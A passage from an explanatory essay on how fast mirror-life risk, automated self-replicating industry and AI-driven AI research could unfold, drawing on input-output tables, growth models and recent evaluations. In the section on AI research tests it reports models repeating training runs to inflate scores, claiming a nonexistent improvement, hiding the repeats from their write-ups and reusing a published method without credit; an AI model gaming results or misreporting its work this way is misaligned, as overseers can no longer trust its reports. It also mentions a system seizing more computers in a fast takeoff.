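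Researchers disagree more about work that stops short of a whole organism. Adamala and colleagues proposed blocking the production of a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, but not research on individual mirror molecules. Many people regard a mirror version of the ribosome, which makes proteins and which every cell needs to live, as an important milestone. Zhu, whose laboratory is trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, expects it to speed up drug discovery considerably. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. At the National Academies workshop, one participant suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while others thought large technical obstacles might remain after it was made.

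Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning and runs a company that works with mirror proteins, wants the limit on research set well short of creating a mirror bacterium. Oehm argues that if the limit is set just before the point of disaster, even a small violation puts the world at risk.

Zhu thinks early limits would do more harm than good, and compares them to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. Zhu would rather update the rules as knowledge grows, and use the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness as a checkpoint. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so Zhu expects there would still be time to regulate.

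Both sides have interests in the outcome. Early limits could restrict Zhu's research. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that much of the recent campaigning about the risk is linked to philanthropies concerned with existential risk. One of these, Open Philanthropy, began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research in 2019, according to Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. It is now Coefficient Giving, where Binder works. These interests do not make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to want experiments from laboratories with no stake in the result.

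A ban on mirror organisms would have very little downside, so it makes sense even if the modellers are right that such organisms would probably die out. A ban on mirror ribosomes could slow the development of useful medicines, and the case for it depends much more on how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be and how many difficult steps would remain. Zhu's checkpoint would work only if those steps took longer than agreeing on and enforcing rules. Kalra and colleagues want work on laws and treaties to begin now because that work takes so long.

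## How fast could automated factories copy themselves?

The world's industrial economy already makes more of itself, since its industries together produce every kind of machine they use. Steel mills, for example, supply the makers of machine tools, and those tools shape parts for new steel mills. Yet industrial output grows by only a few percent a year. Binder argues that growth is slow because firms can build more machines but can't manufacture workers. A country that doubled its factories would have nobody to run the new ones, so countries have little reason to build that many. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines.

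Factories can't make their own workers, just as NASA's lunar factory couldn't have made its own microelectronics and would have had to import them. Each worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. With full automation, AI systems would do all the mental work and machines under their control would do all the physical work, so factories could make their own workforce along with everything else.

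Binder expects capable robots to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. People began using remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Machines can therefore do skilled physical work under competent control, which until now only people could provide.

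### The Von Neumann growth rate

How fast could such an economy expand? The upper limit is its Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output. The simplest case has only one kind of capital, a general-purpose factory. Suppose that each year, after paying for materials and power, it produces new capital worth 0.9 of its own value, and that 0.1 of it wears out. The growth rate is then

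g = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.8, or about ten months.

Construction takes time, however. If output takes L years to become working capital, the factories that open today come from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gL). The growth rate becomes

g = 0.9e^(−gL) − 0.1

Since g is on both sides of the equation, one has to find it by trial and error. A three-month delay gives a growth rate of 0.66 and a doubling time of about 13 months. A two-year delay gives a growth rate of 0.35 and a doubling time of about two years. Long delays also reduce the benefit of more productive factories. If each factory produced twice as much, the doubling time would fall from ten months to five with no delay, but only from 24 months to 16 with a two-year delay.

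A real economy has many industries that depend on one another. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up, what replaces worn-out equipment, and what goes into new capacity:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. The tables A, D and K record how much of each good every industry needs, per dollar of its own output, for those three purposes. The Von Neumann growth rate is the only value of g that allows every industry to have a positive output. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow at that rate.

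### What the American tables give

Binder put numbers into this equation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays, using US government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 used them to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

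Binder added two industries to replace human workers, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot body costs $30,000 in the main estimate. It works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, so it produces about $260,000 of value a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces more than a hundred workers. The number of workers replaced is very uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way.

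The table shows doubling times in months, calculated from Binder's growth rates as revised in May 2026. Each row adds an obstacle to those in the rows above.

| Assumption | Plants run today's hours | Plants run day and night, with normal stops | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
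| Construction takes time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of about a year if it reinvests everything. Methods designed for robots instead of expensive human workers would shorten that time.

The cost of automation matters more than Binder's August summary suggests. Binder wrote there that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much. In the May tables, the doubling time for plants that run day and night rises from 11 months to 18 when robots are ten times as expensive and computing needs are ten times as large.

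Metals are a minor obstacle. As miners turn to poorer ores, they need more equipment for each tonne of metal, perhaps two or three times as much for copper and nickel over the first several doublings. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that growth would slow by only about two percentage points a year.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. For an all-electric economy, Binder gets a doubling time of about 18 months with solar panels and batteries and 17 with nuclear power, even at the lower costs expected by 2030 and before any construction delays. At today's costs, Binder's August essay puts the doubling time closer to two years than one. "About a year" is therefore too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.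 The table's third row makes the milder assumption that mining and drilling need twice as much equipment.

The fourth row assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay is about half the construction time because builders use some of the materials near the end, so six months is reasonable for a factory that takes a year to build.

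Consumption has the largest effect, and it depends on choices that input-output tables cannot predict. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people weigh spending now against having more later. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two countries start with equal output and could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years.

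### The first few years

An economy cannot start growing this fast immediately, because it produces things in the wrong proportions. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output today but would be 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing mix, and construction would rise from 5 percent to 20 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent.

The one-factory example shows why a small start causes only a modest delay. Suppose the ordinary economy invests 10 percent of its income each year in an automated sector that grows at a rate of 0.8 per year and reinvests everything. The automated sector's output catches up with the ordinary economy's in about three years. If the ordinary economy invests only 0.1 percent, catching up takes eight and a half years. Investing a hundred times less delays the catch-up by less than six years because most of the growth comes from reinvestment.

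In Binder's fuller model of the transition, which covers 71 industries, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Power is slow to expand because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment. At first, prices of physical goods would rise as investors outbid one another for machinery and builders, and more people might work in factories than before. Production would grow from almost no robots to tens of millions within a few years.

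In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) checked what suppliers could deliver if demand for robots soared at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

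A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in Western countries. The scarcest robot parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if they used all of it. Suppliers can expand, but wartime experience suggests a limit to how fast. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

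Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which would speed up production mainly after the first few waves. Based on their numbers, Binder's tens of millions of robots would probably arrive a year or two after the end of 2030, a small disagreement given how different the two methods are.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder's model keeps technology fixed, so growth is exponential once the mix of industries settles. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the growth rate to rise. *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

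In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through wearable cameras and giving advice as they work. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that individual workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as office workers switched jobs. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. That looks too high without many new factories, because Binder's figures imply that existing plants could only about double their output even by running nonstop.

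In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and begin to multiply. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. One compares the output of American manufacturers with their physical capital. In 2022 they produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. (The note gives both figures in billions instead of trillions, evidently by mistake.) Better management by AI could cut that to a year or less. This method covers only manufacturers, whereas Binder's also includes the mines and power stations that supply them.

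The other estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over many years. If the number of robots doubled every year, most of the factories would be new, and each robot's price would have to cover much more of that cost. Allowing for this, and for savings on human office work, Davidson and Hadshar again estimate a doubling time of about a year. They trust this method less, and in one place they put the initial doubling time at "a few years".

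Growth then speeds up because robots become cheaper to make as production rises. Learning curves in other industries suggest that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubles once a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. The total time would never exceed six years, however many doublings occurred, so this is hyperbolic growth.

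The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines whose numbers might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar support this estimate by comparing the machines to animals. Populations of fruit flies can double in days and of rats in about six weeks, and both animals have brains and behave in fairly complicated ways. But neither can make steel or computer chips, so they show only that something with a brain can copy itself quickly. Nanofactories would be a closer model, though nobody has built one.

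Their limit on the number of robots is also generous. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, or about two for every three square metres of land. The robots would run out of room for the mines and factories that make them long before there were that many. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower progress in other equipment could hold the robots back. Binder's tables independently support their one-year figure, but the later acceleration depends on learning curves holding across a billionfold increase in production.

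### Could chips or human tasks hold it back?

Advanced chips come from a few extremely complicated factories, so chip-making might limit how fast automated factories could copy themselves. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. Restarting the factories might take decades, because much of the knowledge, such as which setting prevents which fault on a particular machine, is in people's heads.

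Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because chips are so profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Binder's model also suggests that the economy could afford a large expansion. Data centres are 0.5 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix, and all electronics about 6 percent. At a growth rate of 0.6, a chip factory that takes two years to build has to be sized for an economy that more than triples during construction, which is expensive but possible when chips are a small share of output.

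A part can be hard to supply even if it makes up a small share of output, as with NASA's vitamin parts, which weighed little. The industry tables average the most advanced chips with much simpler electronics, so they can't show whether the makers of the most specialized equipment could double their production every year. Chips could plausibly slow the first few doublings a good deal, even if they did not limit growth permanently.

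People may also remain necessary for some tasks. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, leaving people with tasks such as repairing a robot or carrying parts to it. Binder's answer is that displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks. That works well here, because a remaining share of 1 to 5 percent would leave room for between four and seven doublings.

Lee also points out that these tasks are scattered. A displaced accountant in Ohio can't fill a job at a mine in Chile without moving there and learning the work. This would make the last tasks harder to staff than Binder's arithmetic implies, though good pay and AI instructions could bring many people into these jobs.

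Reliability could be a more serious obstacle. Lee worries about robots that need to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. At Binder's prices, a robot has to work for six weeks to earn back its cost. One that lasted a week and could not be repaired cheaply would have a reproduction number well below one.

### Who would buy it, and who would allow it?

Most of the output of Binder's fastest-growing economy would be machinery, materials and power bought by other factories, so consumers would not have to want all of it, as a common objection assumes. Bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. After that, demand is harder to explain unless people want much more luxury or governments use the factories for an arms race. Binder considers an arms race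 a real danger, since a country with a two-year lead and a one-year doubling time would have four times its rival's production.

Slow diffusion might delay the start by a few years, but Binder considers this minor next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, which could be 2030 or 2050. Lee has evidence that physical machines take longer to spread. Six years before the debate, Lee saw small robots delivering lunch on a university campus. They worked well but are still uncommon elsewhere, apparently because of maintenance and thin profits. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid to at least 100 million cheap, repairable ones. It could take much less time if robots designed and ran the factories, but somebody would first have to build the early ones in the ordinary way.

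Governments could also ban or restrict automated factories. Binder thinks stopping them entirely would be very hard, because every country would have to refuse them permanently, even as neighbours that allowed them grew rich. That is a strong argument against expecting a permanent worldwide ban. But an expanding industrial economy would be much easier to control than an escaped microbe, because industry needs land, mines and power lines, which governments can see and usually require permits for. A single permissive country would also need most of those 400 industries, or trading partners willing to supply what it lacked, so a few large economies acting together could slow its expansion considerably.

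### Why economists forecast so much less

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI's abilities stay at their 2023 level. The two also measure different things, since Binder calculates physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If machines became extremely cheap, their number could double many times while their total market value rose much less.

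The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues more generally that rich countries' struggle to keep up growth of even 3 percent a year should make much higher rates seem less plausible. This is good evidence about economies that depend on human workers, but weaker evidence about an economy that can manufacture its workers. The former need new ideas to raise output per person, while the latter could grow by adding more workers without inventing anything.

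Binder concludes that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation will not happen, but concedes that this forecast may be right. For growth to stay slow over a single decade, full automation only has to come late. In August 2026 Binder wrote that AI systems were still not close to AGI and that attempts to automate Binder's job had failed.

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, and commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The tables are good evidence that physical output could double every year or two with existing production methods if no step needed a person. They contain no evidence about when AI and robots will be able to replace people at every step, or whether the machines' owners would reinvest most of what the machines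 made.

### Robots in late 2026

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Most are far more specialized than a human worker. Their number grew by 9 percent that year, a rate that would double it in eight years. China installed 59 percent of the new robots. The federation expects yearly installations to rise from about 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, so it does not foresee runaway growth.

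Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, though from a tiny base. The research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Another firm, Counterpoint, counted about 22,000 in the same period and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, when most of the growth came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places (Eastmoney, 2026, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*).

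In the first half of 2026, only 13 percent of humanoids went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses, while more than 60 percent went to entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). About 4,000 humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses in those six months, compared with roughly 300,000 ordinary industrial robots.

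The humanoids now in use repeat one task in one controlled area. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, robots from the company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months before Figure retired them. A robot called Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution centre. Employers pay Digit's maker about $500,000 to try it. The research firm Gartner predicted in January that fewer than 20 companies would use humanoids in regular production in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028.

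Price is no longer the main obstacle. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* starts from a cost of about $100,000 per humanoid and calculates that a thousandfold increase in production would cut it to $10,000 if robots followed the same learning curve as solar panels. In the first half of 2026, the average humanoid already sold for about $29,600, although that average includes small models. Binder assumes almost exactly that price for a robot that can do a person's job, which the robots now on sale cannot do.

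Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said it would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. That is about a million a year, twice as many as Denain and Rivière estimate the world's supply of reducers could support. Tesla expects to start selling Optimus to other companies around the end of 2027.

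Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited mainly by their control software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, because their hands lack a human hand's sense of touch and the machines wear out too soon. Cotra thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand its own factories, mines and power stations without people. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent.

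Cotra and Lee agree that it is worth tracking how many people AI still depends on. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of workers now keep the chips, power and machines behind AI running, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them.

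## Can AI research speed itself up?

Automated factories that kept making the same machines would grow at a steady percentage rate, but if AI systems did AI research, each improvement could make the researchers better, so the next one might come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and the result an "intelligence explosion".

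I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but each machine might be much harder to design than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore asked how much extra thinking an AI system gets back when it puts its thinking into improving its own thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compared this return to the reproduction factor in Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite.

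If the return is below one, each gain takes so much more work than the last that self-improvement gradually stops. If it is slightly above one, economic growth speeds up as AI systems gradually take over more of the world's thinking. If it is well above one and the gains arrive quickly, a single system could pull far ahead by rewriting its own software or taking over more computers, before anybody had built a new chip factory. This last case resembles a nuclear reactor whose chain reaction can grow without waiting for delayed neutrons.

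Fermi could calculate the threshold because physicists understood neutrons. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understands thinking well enough to do the same for AI, and hoped only to work out which side of the threshold AI would fall on. An AI system might also find a way around an obstacle, whereas uranium cannot push a cadmium rod back out.

### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. AI could improve its own software, including training methods and data. It could design better chips. With robots, it could also build more chips. The table gives the delay in each loop and the paper's estimates of whether progress would accelerate once AI did all the work.

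| Loop | Delay in each cycle | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip design | Many months to make a large stock of new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

These percentages are judgements, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

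Davidson and colleagues expect AI companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely digital and the companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip design depends more on knowledge that specialists at other firms pass on in person. Chip production needs robots, mines and much of the industry that automated factories would need.

The feedback loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also the slowest. Software could bring the most sudden change, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating on existing chips.

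### Where the threshold lies

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of computing power can do. Suppose each doubling of total research effort since the field began yields r doublings of software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the previous doubling of efficiency.

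If AI systems do all the research and computing power stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of research they do per month. The time needed for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

At r = 1 the two effects cancel out, and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling is faster than the last when r is above 1 and slower when r is below 1, though progress continues in both cases. The table uses an assumed time of 12 months for the first doubling.

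| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 34 months | 96 months | 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 25 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 4.4 months | 2.5 years |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over nine years. This is hyperbolic growth, with ε equal to 1 − 1/r in the earlier formula, and it can't continue indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could become about 10 trillion times more efficient, or double in efficiency about 43 times, before reaching physical limits. If efficiency gains keep improving abilities as much as they have recently, those doublings would amount to about four advances as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

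Training time could slow the process much sooner. At r = 1.2, the thirteenth doubling would take three months, as long as it now takes to train a leading model. To go faster, researchers would also have to shorten training, which more efficient methods could help them do.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. If automation cut the first doubling from 12 months to one, every time in the table would be divided by 12. Even at r = 0.8, software would then become a thousand times more efficient in about two years. Progress can therefore be sudden even when r is below the threshold, if full automation arrives quickly and brings a large initial speed-up.

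### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can measure r for fully automated research yet, so researchers estimate it from the history of human research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard economic model of innovation:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ

A is software efficiency, E is current research effort, and θ is a constant. β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any given moment. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than one. The doubling times above are for λ = 1. If λ is lower because parallel researchers duplicate one another's work, the threshold for r is still one, but the doubling times change more slowly.

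The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program that anyone can help to improve. Its developers estimate how much stronger each accepted change makes it. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could easily be above it. The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of effort for this purpose, because tests use computing power as well as programmers' time.

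For four other kinds of software, including image recognition, Epoch AI had much less data, only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of people publishing in the field. The median estimates of r were all above one, but not by a statistically significant margin. For the US economy as a whole, estimates of r are only about 0.3, so ideas seem to become harder to find much faster there than in software.

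Davidson and colleagues rely on a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden, who put r at 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. According to the table, that range covers outcomes from near-stagnation to a thousandfold improvement in two and a half years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns, while Epoch AI sees no strong evidence that software alone could do it. Both conclusions fit the data because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover, and no one has cleanly separated its contribution to software progress from that of researchers' ideas.

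### Can AI systems make discoveries in AI?

The value of r matters only once AI systems can do the research. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of whether they could invent a training method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to running one AI chip for four months, but no internet access. Each had to come up with an idea, run experiments and beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing this technique.

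Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent if one generously ignores how much its method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, but Fable 5 reported one in its write-up. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their records show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up.

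Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without crediting it, but neither model matched the original. Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper. The models therefore had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

This was a demanding test based on a single paper. It compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, and many human researchers would probably have failed with the same budget. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

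Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different design, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more credit for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for a leading AI conference.

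The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had proposed research directions much like the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the main budget unused. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems along the way, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures.

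The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the authors, also argue that AI is a normal technology, which gives them a stake in the result. But blind review has its own problems. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. An AI developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

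AI systems do much better when someone else supplies the question and a way to score the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes asking successive models to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is.

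Anthropic also had a team of agents work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

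The models in these tests are no longer the newest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others in November on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for an employee. This result could also soon be out of date, because progress is fast.

### How much research do the companies hand over?

AI companies can observe their own researchers, but they also have a commercial interest in what they report. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in the company's research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less than the humans. The median researcher by usage was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

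OpenAI says it now has the equivalent of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning makes up a very small part of what the agents write. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

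Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

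None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. An agent that spends three days on a bad idea adds three agent-workdays to the total without advancing the research. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also have far more computing power. The companies' accounts are good evidence that AI now does much of the research work, but weaker evidence of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

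### What could keep the loop from closing?

Computing power is the most serious obstacle. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new method works, and more thinking does not produce the chips needed for training. Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally, so that doubling both doubles research effort but doubling only one raises it by 41 percent. If the number of experiments stays fixed, r has to exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate. This higher threshold applies to estimates of r that combine thinking and experiments, but not to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, which already counts only the thinking.

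In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and other models soon took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. This suggests that computing power is already scarce and that researchers wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed.

Better software could loosen this limit by letting each experiment use less computing, and choosing experiments better would reduce waste. However, Epoch AI warns that the computing needed for experiments may not fall much as software improves. Some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and finding that out requires testing them in a large model. AI could also design better chips, though this would bring the longer delays of the chip loops. Past data suggest that doubling all the effort put into hardware research yields about five doublings of computing power per dollar, far above the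 threshold, although doubling only the thinking would yield less.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Estimates of r already include this effect, because r reflects how much extra work each further improvement takes. But those estimates come from past progress, and the difficulty could rise more steeply as software approaches its limits. Human researchers have kept making progress partly because their numbers and budgets grew, whereas AI researchers on fixed hardware could multiply only through the improvements they found.

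Some of the work may also still need people. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that its agents produce so much code. By Amdahl's law, if people still did 5 percent of the work at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times faster. At that limit, a year of progress would still take less than three weeks.

Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its models do well. It also sees signs that the models' judgement is improving. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. In April 2026 its best model suggested a better step than the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model in November 2025. But in a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well,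 the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. The results suggest that AI can already help some projects that have gone off course, but would often make a good researcher's decisions worse.

### Signs that the loop is closing

The most direct sign that AI research is speeding itself up would be software efficiency doubling in less and less time while computing power and the number of human researchers stayed the same. No leading company holds either fixed, so analysts would have to subtract the effects of growth in both. Anthropic notes that the length of task AI models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven months earlier. This acceleration could come from larger budgets as well as from AI's own contributions.

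Measuring doubling times could also take too long. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the first three doublings take 32 months, and the third is only two and a half months shorter than the first. Ordinary variation could easily hide a difference that small. If the first doubling took one month, all three would take less than three months.

Earlier signs would come from AI research work. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings most worth watching are those for deciding what to work on and when to abandon it, because agents already do much of the coding. Another sign would be that people intervene less often in long projects. If an AI system could repeatedly match new human discoveries it had not seen, and its results needed no more checking than a human colleague's,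 it would have overcome the main failures in the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May. That would be a major step, but a model could do it by following a recipe written by people. To show that AI improvement had become self-sustaining, the successor would have to be better because of improvements the first model found, and then find further improvements of its own without waiting for people or more chips.

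## What difference does suddenness make to preparation?

Exponential growth gives little warning, because a process that doubles steadily uses most of its supply in the last few doublings. If it has used a share f of everything it can consume, then

warning time = doubling time × log₂(1/f)

When f is a thousandth, log₂(1,000) is almost exactly ten, so ten doublings remain.

| Share already used | Doublings left | Doubles every 20 minutes | Doubles every week | Doubles every year |
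|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billionth | 30 | 10 hours | 30 weeks | 30 years |
| A millionth | 20 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 20 weeks | 20 years |
| A thousandth | 10 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| A tenth | 3.3 | 66 minutes | 23 days | 3.3 years |

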